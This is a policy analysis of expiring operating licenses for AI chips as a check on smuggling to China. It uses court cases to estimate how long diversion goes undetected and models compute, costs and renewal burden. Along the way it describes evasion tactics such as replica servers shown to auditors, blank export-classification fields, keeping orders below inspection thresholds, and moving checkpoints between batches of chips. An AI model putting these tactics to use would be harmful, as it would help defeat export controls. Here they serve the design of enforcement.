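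The danger is that the owner of record, the person or company the issuer has on file for the chip, will renew its license. Petrie expects requests to reach the issuer through the chip's owner. If that owner is a party to the diversion, the request may look like one that follows a routine restart. Exposure then depends on the check the issuer makes at this point, before the chip has done any work for its new holder. If the chip must pass a check before it runs, average exposure without a margin is T(1/p − 1), which is zero if the check is perfect. At a catch rate of 20 percent, it is 120 days for 30-day licenses and 28 days for 7-day licenses, only slightly less than the 135 and 31.5 days when the chip can run before its first check.

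An issuer could demand stronger evidence after a restart than at a routine renewal, because every chip that travels without power must restart before anyone can use it. Lawful owners also restart their machines, so they would have to meet the same demand. The stronger requirement would not help when a chip changes hands without moving, for example when a forbidden buyer takes over a running data center, because the power stays on and the new user gets whatever time is left on the license.

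## How long diversion has gone undetected

Court records are the best evidence of how long diversion goes undetected. In the American cases with usable dates, officials usually acted more than six months after the first chips were diverted, and in one case perhaps almost three years after. The shortest lag was ten days or less, for chips that agents found in a New Jersey warehouse before they were shipped abroad.

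### Discovery comes before charges

Most smuggling cases become public when prosecutors announce charges, but investigators may have known about them for years. If someone had told the license issuer when investigators first knew, it could have refused renewal from then on.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plot to buy servers from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. The accused ordered 750 servers in October 2023, and prosecutors charged them in March 2026, 29 months later. But Nvidia and Super Micro had alerted the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. The purchase, worth about $170 million, seems to have collapsed by February 2024. An issuer that relied on published charges would have learned of these buyers about two years later.

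The Houston case has more exact dates. In *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent describes how investigators removed about $30 million worth of chips and servers from the New Jersey warehouse on May 13, 2025. The agent swore out the complaint against one of the alleged smugglers 199 days later, on November 28, and the court sealed it at first. Another defendant, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas, had pleaded guilty on October 10, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, but his case became public only in December. A regulator working with the investigators could have refused licenses from May, while a chip maker issuing the licenses itself might have kept signing them for another seven months.

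Investigators may even want the issuer to keep signing licenses. After the seizure, the owners thought an undercover agent had stolen their chips. He let them believe it, and they agreed to pay him $1 million for the chips' return. Over the next week they gave him the names of six people who would inspect the goods, then wired the money. A sudden refusal to license those chips might have warned the suspects. An operating license scheme therefore needs a rule on whether an investigation can postpone a refusal.

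On the other hand, an issuer needs less proof than a prosecutor. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers 14 defendants and mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence. Such a ruling can ruin a prosecutor's case, but an issuer could still demand a location test before signing another license.

### Lags in the known cases

Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*. The U.S. attorney said Hsu was arrested in May 2025 and that his conviction was the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster.

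Agents knew about the smuggling network's pallets in New Jersey by May 10, 2025, when a logistics company representative described them in an interview. The first exports had left 191 to 221 days earlier, depending on when in the previous October they shipped. Agents may have detected the diversion sooner, because Fox writes that they were already investigating the scheme.

The last batch had a much shorter lag. According to a timeline the alleged smugglers wrote while preparing a cover story, they took delivery of the chips between April 30 and May 9. If that is right, agents heard about these chips one to ten days after delivery. Lags within the same investigation therefore ranged from a few days to about seven months. Measuring from a scheme's first shipment gives the lag for the chips that were missing longest, and if the scheme grows over time, most of its chips will have been missing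 for much less time.

The Los Angeles case probably has the longest lag between export and detection. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that ALX Solutions allegedly exported chips from October 2022 to July 2025. Investigators found at least 20 shipments in its records to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The money for them came from Hong Kong and China, not from the freight companies, and included $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Prosecutors also point to a falsely labeled shipment in December 2024. If officials caught that label at the time, the lag for the first chips was 25 to 27 months. If they found it only when they reviewed the records, the lag could be as long as 34 months.

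The scheme in the Super Micro case began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia, acting as a front for Chinese customers, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased. They put shipments on hold and began audits, but two of the defendants allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, as *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* recounts. The first audit with a known date took place in August 2025.

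FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called the Super Micro indictment a major success for law enforcement, but it came late for most of the hardware. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. These servers had been gone for about three months by the August audit and for ten to eleven months when the charges became public in March 2026.

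A more recent case has no public date of discovery. Greg Lui, the owner of the California company EarthMade Computer, allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A grand jury indicted Lui on September 29, 2026. The earliest servers had left 33 to 45 months before the indictment, but investigators may have known about the shipments for much of that time.

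Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on August 24, 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The prosecutors say 74 reached China and 56 never left Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Nvidia unveiled the B300 in March 2025, so the diversion can't have gone undetected for more than 17 months.

| Case | First diversion | First dated suspicion | First official action | Charges | Status in December 2026 |
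|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | October 2024 | By May 10, 2025 | Seizure, May 13, 2025 | Public in December 2025 | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; the rest is alleged |
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | Possibly December 2024 | August 2025 | August 2025 | Alleged |
| Super Micro | 2024 | Company audit, August 2025 | Commerce inspection, December 2025 | March 2026 | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
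| Lui | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | September 2026 | Alleged |
| Keelung | March 2025 or later | Unknown | 56 servers stopped, date unknown | August 2026 | Alleged |

These dates give the following lags for the earliest chips in each case. The figures in the middle column are probably too high, since someone may have suspected diversion before the first date on record.

| Case | Lag if the issuer learned at the first dated suspicion | Lag if it waited for public charges |
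|---|---|---|
| Houston | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months |
| Los Angeles | 25 to 27 months | 33 to 34 months |
| Super Micro | 7 to 20 months | 15 to 27 months |
| Lui | Unknown | 33 to 45 months |
| Keelung | Unknown | Up to 17 months |

An issuer could have found reasons for doubt earlier, before it signed a first license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* covers a Tampa case in which the buyer was allegedly a firm called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors said the firm had never completed a real-estate deal, EconoTimes reports. ALX Solutions shipped to companies that never paid it, and EarthMade received its payments from shipping companies. None of this proves smuggling, but an issuer that asked each new owner who was paying and where the chips would run might have refused some of these buyers.

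### Inspections that smugglers prepared for

The Super Micro audit of August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors say the auditors were looking at the defendants' replicas. An issuer that accepted this audit as its renewal check would have renewed the chip licenses for 2,107 servers for a Chinese buyer.

A recording from December 18, the day before the Commerce Department's inspection, allegedly shows the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and others relabeling the replicas. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. In the charges, they describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officials believed it.

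One announced visit failed to expose the diversion, and the result of another is unclear. Two visits are far too few to estimate a catch rate, since even a check that catches 70 percent of diverted chips could miss once by chance. This failure had little to do with chance, however, because the smugglers knew in advance that the auditors would count machines and read labels, and they supplied replica machines and labels. It would be prudent to assume that announced visits have a catch rate near zero when the smuggler is well organized, and a higher one when the smuggler is careless. Thousands of replicas and a rented warehouse cost little compared with $2.5 billion in sales.

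Surveillance cameras recording continuously in the warehouse filmed the preparations, which a scheduled visit could easily have missed, but somebody still had to obtain the footage and watch it.

Operating licenses would have made this deception harder. The replicas went back into the manufacturer's boxes before the December inspection, to make it look as if the buyer was storing the servers. A server in a box uses no licenses, so if the buyer had been requesting new licenses every month for machines it claimed to be storing, the issuer could have spotted the contradiction in its own records. Smugglers would presumably adapt by setting up the replicas in racks, powered on, and then only a signing test would distinguish them from real servers.

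The Keelung case concerns checks before the sale. The seller's staff must visit any customer buying more than eight high-end servers, according to the prosecutors' document that ABC News describes. Fifty of the servers nevertheless went through Indonesia, and 16 went directly to China. Prosecutors accuse some of the defendants of building fake websites and falsifying information. They call an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorized the chips' release. If that is true, a visit would have done little good, because the person who could approve the sale was part of the scheme.

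Another eight servers, the most a customer could buy without a visit, went through a company in Japan that some of the defendants had set up. The number might be a coincidence, but any fixed threshold gives buyers a reason to stay just below it. A rule for renewal checks that exempted small owners would have the same weakness.

The 56 servers that stayed in Taiwan belonged to a single failed attempt and were stopped before export, while a renewal check has to find chips that have already left. Treating those servers as evidence of a 43 percent catch rate would therefore also be wrong.

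### How much inspection is possible

The Houston investigation gives a rough idea of how much labor a thorough physical check takes. On May 27, 2025, before paying for chips they believed were stolen, the alleged smugglers sent six inspectors to a warehouse. The inspectors opened every box and compared the contents with a list of 179 items, mostly circuit boards that hold several chips each, and finished late in the day. At that pace, the same team would need about 12 working days to check the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro audit, without switching any of them on.

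Government visits to any one site seem rare. The Justice Department's account of the Super Micro case mentions one Commerce inspection of a buyer that had been purchasing servers for one to two years. If inspectors visited a site once every two years, a chip with 90-day licenses would come up for renewal about eight times between visits, and one with weekly licenses 104 times. Almost all of those renewals would have to depend on paperwork or an automatic test.

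Paper records also help only if somebody reads them. On March 12, 2025, a shipping company in New York began filing export declarations for "adapter" parts that left the export-control classification blank. Fox describes this as a known tactic for hiding a shipment's contents. Agents searched the government's database for the company's filings in May, after the investigation had led them to it. By then, the first declarations had been available for seven to eleven weeks. An automatic alert for blank fields might have shortened the lag without extra inspectors, although it would also have flagged honest exporters who leave fields blank.

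On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced an export license rule for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The rule closes a gap that the Los Angeles defendants allegedly used. EconoTimes reports that their paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid because exports to those countries didn't require a license at the time. Officials will now examine more buyers before the chips leave. An issuer of operating licenses could also use the export license applications to record where each chip is supposed to be.

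The rule does not make later inspections easier, and it may increase the number of approved sites that need them. It also exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Hao Global, ALX Solutions and EarthMade were all American companies, so a smuggler with an American front company might still avoid the requirement, depending on how strictly Commerce treats the foreign firm that receives the goods.

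### The schemes that nobody has found

The lag before detection can be measured only for schemes that someone has discovered. The record is missing the longest lags, which belong to schemes that are still running or that ended without anyone noticing.

This bias can be large. Suppose that smuggling schemes have started at a steady rate since the restrictions began in October 2022, and that each scheme has the same chance of discovery every month, with discovery taking 36 months on average. By December 2026, investigators would have found only 46 percent of the schemes. The average lag among those would be about 13 months, which would make investigators seem nearly three times as fast as they are.

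Real cases differ from this model in some ways that shorten the typical lag before detection and others that lengthen it. Prosecutors may never charge anyone over a shipment that a supplier or customs officer quietly stops, so some very short lags are missing too. Large schemes also attract more attention than small ones. In the Super Micro case, growth in orders led the compliance staff to intervene. A smuggler who moves 20 chips a month may go undetected for much longer.

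Estimates of the total volume suggest that the court cases leave out many smuggled chips. Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The Super Micro, Lui and Houston cases together involve about $2.85 billion worth of hardware that allegedly or admittedly went to China, which is between 80,000 and 100,000 chips at $28,000 to $35,000 each. That price range assumes eight chips to a server and is based on two cases. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and the 750 servers in the Thailand case would have cost about $227,000 each.

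That is about a fifth of the estimated total. The true share is probably lower, because the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case may have kept some of the servers it bought, many of those servers contained newer and more expensive chips, and some of Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023. The comparison is crude, and the 450,000 figure is uncertain because smugglers do not report their sales. But unless that figure is several times too high, most smuggled chips moved through schemes that do not appear in any of these cases, and their detection lag so far is the entire time since they were diverted.

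### Comparing the lags with license lengths

If the issuer renews licenses on request, a diverted chip keeps running until the diversion is detected, and then for half a license period on average. The table applies this to four detection lags from the cases, assuming no grace period and no stock of licenses.

| Detection lag | 1-day licenses | 7-day licenses | 30-day licenses | 90-day licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
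| 10 days (last Houston batch, at most) | 10.5 days | 13.5 days | 25 days | 55 days |
| 200 days (first Houston exports) | 200.5 days | 203.5 days | 215 days | 245 days |
| 320 days (Super Micro servers of spring 2025, until the charges) | 320.5 days | 323.5 days | 335 days | 365 days |
| 900 days (first Los Angeles exports, roughly) | 900.5 days | 903.5 days | 915 days | 945 days |

Going from 90-day to daily licenses cuts the running time by 44.5 days in every row, which is 81 percent of it in the top row, 18 percent at a lag of 200 days and 5 percent at 900. When lags are as long as in the Houston and Los Angeles cases, an issuer that waits for news of diversion has little reason to impose weekly licenses on lawful owners, and almost none to choose daily licenses over weekly ones.

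Short licenses look much better if each renewal includes a check, because the check only has to do better than a slow investigation. To expose diverted chips as quickly on average as an investigation with the 200-day lag, a check would have to catch 37 percent of them at each renewal with 90-day licenses, 14 percent with 30-day licenses, 3.4 percent with weekly licenses, and 0.5 percent with daily licenses. An automatic location test that smugglers can usually fool might therefore expose diversion faster than investigators have, if the issuer repeated it every week. This holds only if a smuggler who passes one test can still fail the next, which the reuse of the Super Micro replicas gives reason to doubt.

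In each of these cases, prosecutors describe a buyer or middleman who intended from the start to send the chips to China. None involves a theft from a lawful data center, so they provide no evidence on how quickly an honest owner would notice and report a loss. An issuer would probably hear about such a theft within days, and the top row of the table may be a fair guide to that situation.

When a dishonest buyer orders the chips, the check before the first license may matter more than any renewal. Many of these servers went almost straight from the supplier to a freight company and then to China. If they had left the factory without a license, the smuggler would have had to request one for chips that had never run anywhere else. If that request had been refused, the Chinese customer would have had a server that never worked, and the detection lag would have been zero.

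## What a chip is worth while its license lasts

A diverted chip that stops after 90 days is worth much less than one that runs for years, but how much less depends on the buyer. A company that rents out computing power has to earn back what it paid, while a government that wants to train one particular model may accept a loss if the chips run until training ends. A license too short for the company to recover its money may therefore still give the government enough time.

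### Break-even time for a commercial buyer

The break-even time is how long a chip must run to earn back its price. A chip that costs $30,000 and rents for $2.50 an hour earns $60 a day and breaks even after 500 days. A buyer who expects no renewal would therefore expect to lose money even on a chip licensed for several months.

The 500 days assume a paying customer for every hour and free electricity. Suppose the chip is rented out 80 percent of the time and draws 1.5 kilowatts, cooling included, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It then earns $48 a day, uses $3.60 of electricity, and breaks even after 676 days. In general:

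- Break-even time = price ÷ (24 × hourly rent × share of hours rented − daily running cost)

Electricity hardly affects a chip's value. Idle time matters more, and smuggled chips probably sit idle more than others. According to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*, Nvidia considers data centers built with smuggled products technically and financially inefficient. Nvidia does not support diverted machines, so their owners have to find spare parts and expertise elsewhere.

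### Prices in late 2026

The $2.50 rent is slightly low for an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts actual deals in mid-October at $2.74, against a median advertised price of $3.53. The newer B300, which dominates recent reports from the Chinese black market, rents for far more. It cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on November 24, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 on November 28, without naming its index. A few days of price movement can't explain the gap between $7.19 and $10.85, so the calculations below use the lower figure and show the higher one as a check.

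A B300 server, which holds eight chips, sold for about $400,000 in the United States in June, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put Chinese prices in late November at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000 by then. Each chip, with its share of the server, therefore costs a lawful buyer between $50,000 and $85,000.

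Chinese prices have risen much faster. The same server cost about 4 million yuan (about $550,000) in late 2025, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). The price approached $1 million in April, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*, and passed $1.1 million in June. By December 3 the asking price was $3 million, or $375,000 per chip, and Shenzhen resellers had none in stock, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

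Smuggling costs can explain very little of that premium. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) models two large operations and estimates how much less computing power per dollar the smuggled chips would provide. The loss is 20 percent if smugglers buy small batches through many shell companies, and 3 percent if they set up real cloud companies as fronts and buy in bulk. A 20 percent loss is equivalent to paying 25 percent more for each chip. The ranges are very wide (up to 96 percent in the first case), and the estimates assume that smugglers only cover their costs. In 2025, smuggled racks of B200 chips sold for 50 percent above American prices, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. Scarcity therefore probably explains most of today's premium.

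Expiring licenses would lower the black-market price of chips. A buyer who pays $375,000 for a chip that should run for years would offer much less for one that stops when its license expires. But smugglers can't sell below cost for long, so smuggling is viable only if a chip can earn its buyer at least the lawful price plus the cost of smuggling before it stops. That total is $62,500, using the lower American price and adding 25 percent for smuggling.

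| Price per B300 chip | Always rented, free power, $7.19 an hour | Rented 80 percent of the time, power paid, $7.19 | Same, at $10.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (lower American price) | 290 days | 375 days | 246 days |
| $62,500 (with smuggling costs) | 362 days | 469 days | 307 days |
| $85,000 (higher American price) | 493 days | 638 days | 418 days |
| $375,000 (black market) | 2,173 days | 2,814 days | 1,843 days |

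The last two columns assume each chip draws 2 kilowatts, which costs $4.80 a day in electricity. In the middle case, the chip earns $133 a day after electricity, or about $930 over a 7-day license, $4,000 over 30 days and $12,000 over 90 days. Even with a 90-day license, the smuggler recovers only 19 percent of their $62,500.

American rents may be the wrong measure of what a chip can earn in Shenzhen. 方 reports that B300 rents inside China have risen almost 10 percent since mid-November, but doesn't give them in dollars. For a 90-day license to pay for a $62,500 chip, the Chinese rent would have to be about $36 an hour, five times the American rate. That seems unlikely but not absurd, since the servers themselves cost five to six times as much there. A 30-day license would need $109 an hour, fifteen times the American rate. The conclusion that a few months is short enough for commercial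 buyers therefore has some margin for error, and the margin is much larger for a 30-day license.

Old chips also hold their value in China, so an early expiry costs the buyer more. Servers with the five-year-old A100 tripled in price there, to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). A chip that works for five years still has 95 percent of its working life left after 90 days.

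Expiry would hurt lenders too. A Bloomberg investigation found that a company in Shanghai had pledged a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). The rack holds 72 chips, so the loan is about $194,000 per chip. No sensible bank would lend that much against hardware that might stop working within three months.

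The same logic applies to lawful owners tempted to sell. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Washington restricted Chinese firms' remote access in November, sellers offered thousands of B300s, some of them meant for data centers with Chinese customers. An owner with unwanted chips can sell them to another lawful buyer or look for a smuggler who pays several times as much. If the chips needed licenses, the smuggler could no longer offer that price unless both sides expected the renewals to continue.

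### When the buyer expects renewals

A buyer who expects to deceive the issuer will compare the break-even time with the average exposure, not with the length of one license. If a chip costs $62,500 and is worth $133 a day, the buyer comes out ahead if the chip runs for more than 469 days on average.

Suppose the issuer renews on request and learns of the diversion after 200 days, roughly the lag in the Houston case. With 90-day licenses, the chip runs for 245 days and the buyer recovers about half the cost. With a lag of 900 days, the buyer recovers about twice the cost, and switching to 7-day licenses barely changes this. The buyer can therefore lose money even if the chip runs for several times the license length, but not if investigators take years to discover the diversion.

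Renewal checks make the license length matter again. If each check catches 5 percent of diverted chips, the average exposure is 585 days with 30-day licenses, which is long enough for the buyer to profit, and 136.5 days with 7-day licenses, which is too short. If each check catches 20 percent, 30-day licenses also make diversion unprofitable, because the average exposure falls to 135 days. A buyer who deceives every check will earn the money back whatever the license length.

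### One training run before expiry

A buyer who wants a trained model cares about how much computation the chips can do before they stop. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) took 10,000 chips as the size of a large AI cluster, and this example uses the same number. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and averages 40 percent of that in training. Together, the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or 3.5 × 10^23 per day, and reach a total of 10^25 operations after 29 days.

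| License | Operations by the example site before expiry |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 |

Developers of the strongest models seldom publish how much computation they used for training, so the comparison relies on somewhat older models and, for GPT-4 and Grok 4, on outside estimates.

| Model | Training computation | Time on the example site |
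|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | 58 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 110 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | 4 years |

In 7 days, the site could not complete enough computation to train DeepSeek-V3. A 30-day license would allow enough to train DeepSeek-V3 three times, but only half of what GPT-4 required. A 90-day license would allow enough to train GPT-4, or four-fifths of what Llama 3.1 405B required. None of these licenses would allow nearly enough to train Grok 4, which needed far more computation than 10,000 chips of this speed can supply in a few months. The comparison probably understates the danger, because training methods have improved since 2023 and 10^25 operations now produce a better model.

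The actual runs also lasted longer than a month. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about 55 days. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which is 80 days on 16,000 chips. A 30-day license would have interrupted both runs, while a 90-day license would have let them finish. But a smuggler can shorten a run by using more chips, so the length of past runs is a weaker guide to license length than the amount of computation they used.

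Faster chips have the same effect. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic commonly used in training, so 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 operations in about 13 days. A license that lasts a fixed number of days therefore permits more computation with each new chip generation, unless the issuer shortens it or sets the limit in operations.

This buyer also does not care about breaking even. At $30,000 per chip plus 25 percent for smuggling, the example site costs $375 million. Renting the same number of H100s for 29 days would cost about $19 million at October's transaction price. No business would pay twenty times the going rate to train a model, but a government that cannot rent the chips might. To stop this buyer, the license must expire before the training is done.

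### Time lost before the first computation

A license measured in calendar time also runs down while the chip sits in a truck or a customs shed. The issuer can subtract this time from what the buyer gets, but there is little evidence on how long transit takes. The delivery times in news reports usually measure how long a manufacturer takes to fill an order. Grunewald and Aird cite orders in China that were expected to take over half a year. The smuggler loses no license time during such a wait, because the chip has not been made yet.

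When agents seized the last batch in the Houston case, it had spent four to thirteen days in a New Jersey warehouse and still had to cross the Pacific. Installation takes time too. Nvidia said in 2024 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began training at its Memphis site 19 days after the first rack arrived, which was unusually fast for a very large, well-supplied site with the power and cooling ready. A secret site would probably need longer, although a buyer with a single server could have it running within a day.

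For the example site, a reasonable guess is 10 days for freight and resale plus 20 days for installation. Finishing all three steps in 10 days would be very quick.

| Time lost | 7-day license | 30-day license | 90-day license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Nothing | 6.9 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | Nothing | Nothing | 2.1 × 10^25 |

A 7-day license expires on the way in both rows, and a 30-day license probably expires before training starts. A 90-day license leaves enough time to run GPT-4's training computation, even after a month of delays.

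Collecting the chips may take longer than moving them. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* cites traders who told the New York Times that customers often order 200 to 300 chips at a time. The example site would need 33 to 50 such orders. Suppose the orders are spread evenly over 60 days, and each chip starts with a fresh 90-day calendar license and takes ten days to arrive. The last chips arrive on day 70 and the first licenses expire on day 90, so the whole cluster can work together for only 20 days, minus installation time. But a large smuggler can be much quicker. In the Super Micro case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in about three weeks, or roughly 15,000 chips at $35,000 each.

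These subtractions apply only to calendar licenses. If the license counts clock cycles, the buyer gets all 30 or 90 days of running time, or none if switching the chip off erases its allowance. An accomplice who can still obtain renewals might wait until every chip is installed and then request all the renewals, which would remove the advantage of a calendar license. Transit time therefore protects well against plain theft but much less well against a dishonest owner.

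### The nuclear inspectors' timeliness rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sets deadlines in a similar way. It starts with a "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for one bomb, including processing losses. It then estimates how quickly a state could turn that material into a weapon and tries to detect a diversion within a corresponding time.

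| Nuclear material | Long-standing detection goal |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | One month |
| The same materials in used fuel, where they must first be separated | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, which needs enrichment or a reactor first | One year |

These goals apply where the agency has not concluded that a state is free of undeclared nuclear material. It can use longer goals where it has reached that conclusion. Similarly, an issuer of operating licenses might grant more time to an owner with a proven record.

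For chips, the significant quantity would be an amount of computation, and the time to turn chips into a dangerous model would be transit, installation and training. At the example site, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, that is 30 + 29 = 59 days. The longest possible exposure must be shorter than this to stop the run in time. If a thief cannot renew the license, the exposure can last no longer than the license itself, so a 30-day license is safe and a 90-day license is not. If the issuer renews on request, the detection lag plus the license length must fit within 59 days. With 30-day licenses and no grace period, the issuer would have to discover the diversion within 29 days.

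That is much faster than the inspections CNAS proposed. Inspectors would have to examine 229 randomly chosen chips to be 90 percent confident of noticing if 10,000 out of a million went missing. CNAS would do this every six months, which comes to about 460 inspections a year. In six months the example site could perform 6.3 × 10^25 operations, more than training Llama 3.1 405B required. Repeating the sample every 29 days would take about 2,900 inspections a year, or about 29,000 if the stock were ten million chips. By CNAS's estimates, 30,000 inspections a year would cost $10 to $12 million in staff, equipment and handling, so finding the chips' owners and getting them to cooperate may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

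The comparison with nuclear material doesn't hold for the size of the theft, because ten times as many chips do the same training in about a tenth of the time, whereas separating plutonium from used fuel takes time however much a state has stolen. Training that takes 29 days with 10,000 chips would take three days with 100,000 and 289 days with 1,000. An issuer therefore has to decide how many chips a smuggler could plausibly gather before it can base a single license length on training time. It could give large sites shorter licenses than small ones, although a smuggler might then collect chips from many small sites.

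The computation threshold is also a matter of judgment, because no physical quantity determines it and the right figure will keep changing as training methods improve. Even the IAEA's bomb-sized quantities are disputed after decades of use. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the agency should cut its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Cutting the computation threshold by a factor of eight would shorten the training time at the example site from 29 days to less than four.

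Developers regularly save a model's state during training, so a smuggler could also move a half-trained model to another batch of chips when the first batch's licenses expire. Three batches of 10,000 chips, each running for 30 days in turn, can complete the same 90-day run as one batch with 90-day licenses. The smuggler would need three times as many chips and could hide each theft for a shorter time, so the shorter license still raises the cost, but it doesn't cap the size of the model.

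Training time is still useful for ruling out license lengths that are clearly too long. If 10,000 stolen chips can finish a dangerous run in two months, a one-year license will not stop it. The IAEA also accepts imperfect deadlines. It has long estimated that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, but it aims to detect the diversion of that metal within a month, presumably because more frequent inspections would be too burdensome.

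### Uses that begin on the first day

A stolen chip has uses other than training a large model. A buyer can run an existing model on the first day or carry out hundreds of small experiments, and either is worth something even if the chip stops working a week later. No license length prevents this unless the chip arrives with no licensed operating time.

Even so, the license limits how much total computing the chips can do. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours, compared with 438 million over five years. A buyer who wants to serve a popular AI product needs computing power every day, and would have to keep replacing the expired chips.

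Expiring licenses could greatly reduce a country's supply of smuggled chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that 450,000 chips were smuggled into China over two years, an average of 616 a day. Without licenses, nearly all of them would still be running. If every chip stopped working seven days after diversion, about 4,300 smuggled chips would be working at any one time. The figure would be about 18,500 with 30 days and 55,500 with 90 days. The real numbers would probably be lower, because smugglers would sell far fewer chips if each one lasted only a month.

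This reply is convincing for commercial services, whose value builds up steadily, but less so for uses that are valuable immediately. A group that has stolen a model capable of finding software flaws might do serious damage with it in a few days. Results from small experiments and finished models also remain useful after the chips stop, and a finished model can run on Chinese chips or on older ones that need no license. For these buyers, shortening a license from 90 days to 30 cuts the computation by two-thirds but may reduce the harm by much less.

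## What frequent renewal costs and how it fails

Switching from 90-day to weekly licenses makes every lawful owner renew about 13 times as often. Software can handle this for almost nothing at a site with an internet connection, as long as the renewals succeed. Most of the cost comes from failed renewals, and that cost depends on how long a license lasts and how early owners apply to renew it.

### Counting renewals

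If owners use each license until it expires, a million chips need 365 million renewals a year with daily licenses and about 12 million with 30-day licenses. Daily licenses average only about 12 renewals per second, and an ordinary processor can produce thousands of signatures per second. Petrie's 2025 design would multiply the number of signatures, because each security block on a chip needs its own license. With 1,000 blocks per chip, daily licenses for a million chips would require about 11,600 signatures per second, which a few servers could handle.

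People can't keep up with such numbers. If an official spent one minute on each chip's request, 30-day licenses would require about 100 full-time staff and daily licenses about 3,000. An owner with thousands of identical chips would presumably file one request for all of them, so fewer staff would be needed. Petrie expects owners to automate most of the reporting and loading, and notes that most AI chips belong to large companies that can do this.

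Some GPU owners may already renew every day. Nvidia sells licenses for virtual GPUs, which let several users share one graphics chip. A user on VMware Communities, a technical forum, says the default license period is one day, but a forum post is weak evidence, and this one gives no failure rate. According to Nvidia, a virtual GPU that starts without a license slows down after 20 minutes, and general computing on it stops after 24 hours.

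Renewal is harder at air-gapped sites, where staff carry the licenses in by hand. There seem to be no published figures for the labor, so suppose each delivery takes two people four hours at $100 per person-hour. In that time they export the chips' requests, screen the storage devices and load the new licenses.

| License | Renewals a year for a million chips | Staff hours a year at one air-gapped site | Staff cost a year at that site |
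|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 million | 2,920 | $292,000 |
| 7 days | 52 million | 417 | $42,000 |
| 30 days | 12 million | 97 | $9,700 |
| 90 days | 4 million | 32 | $3,200 |

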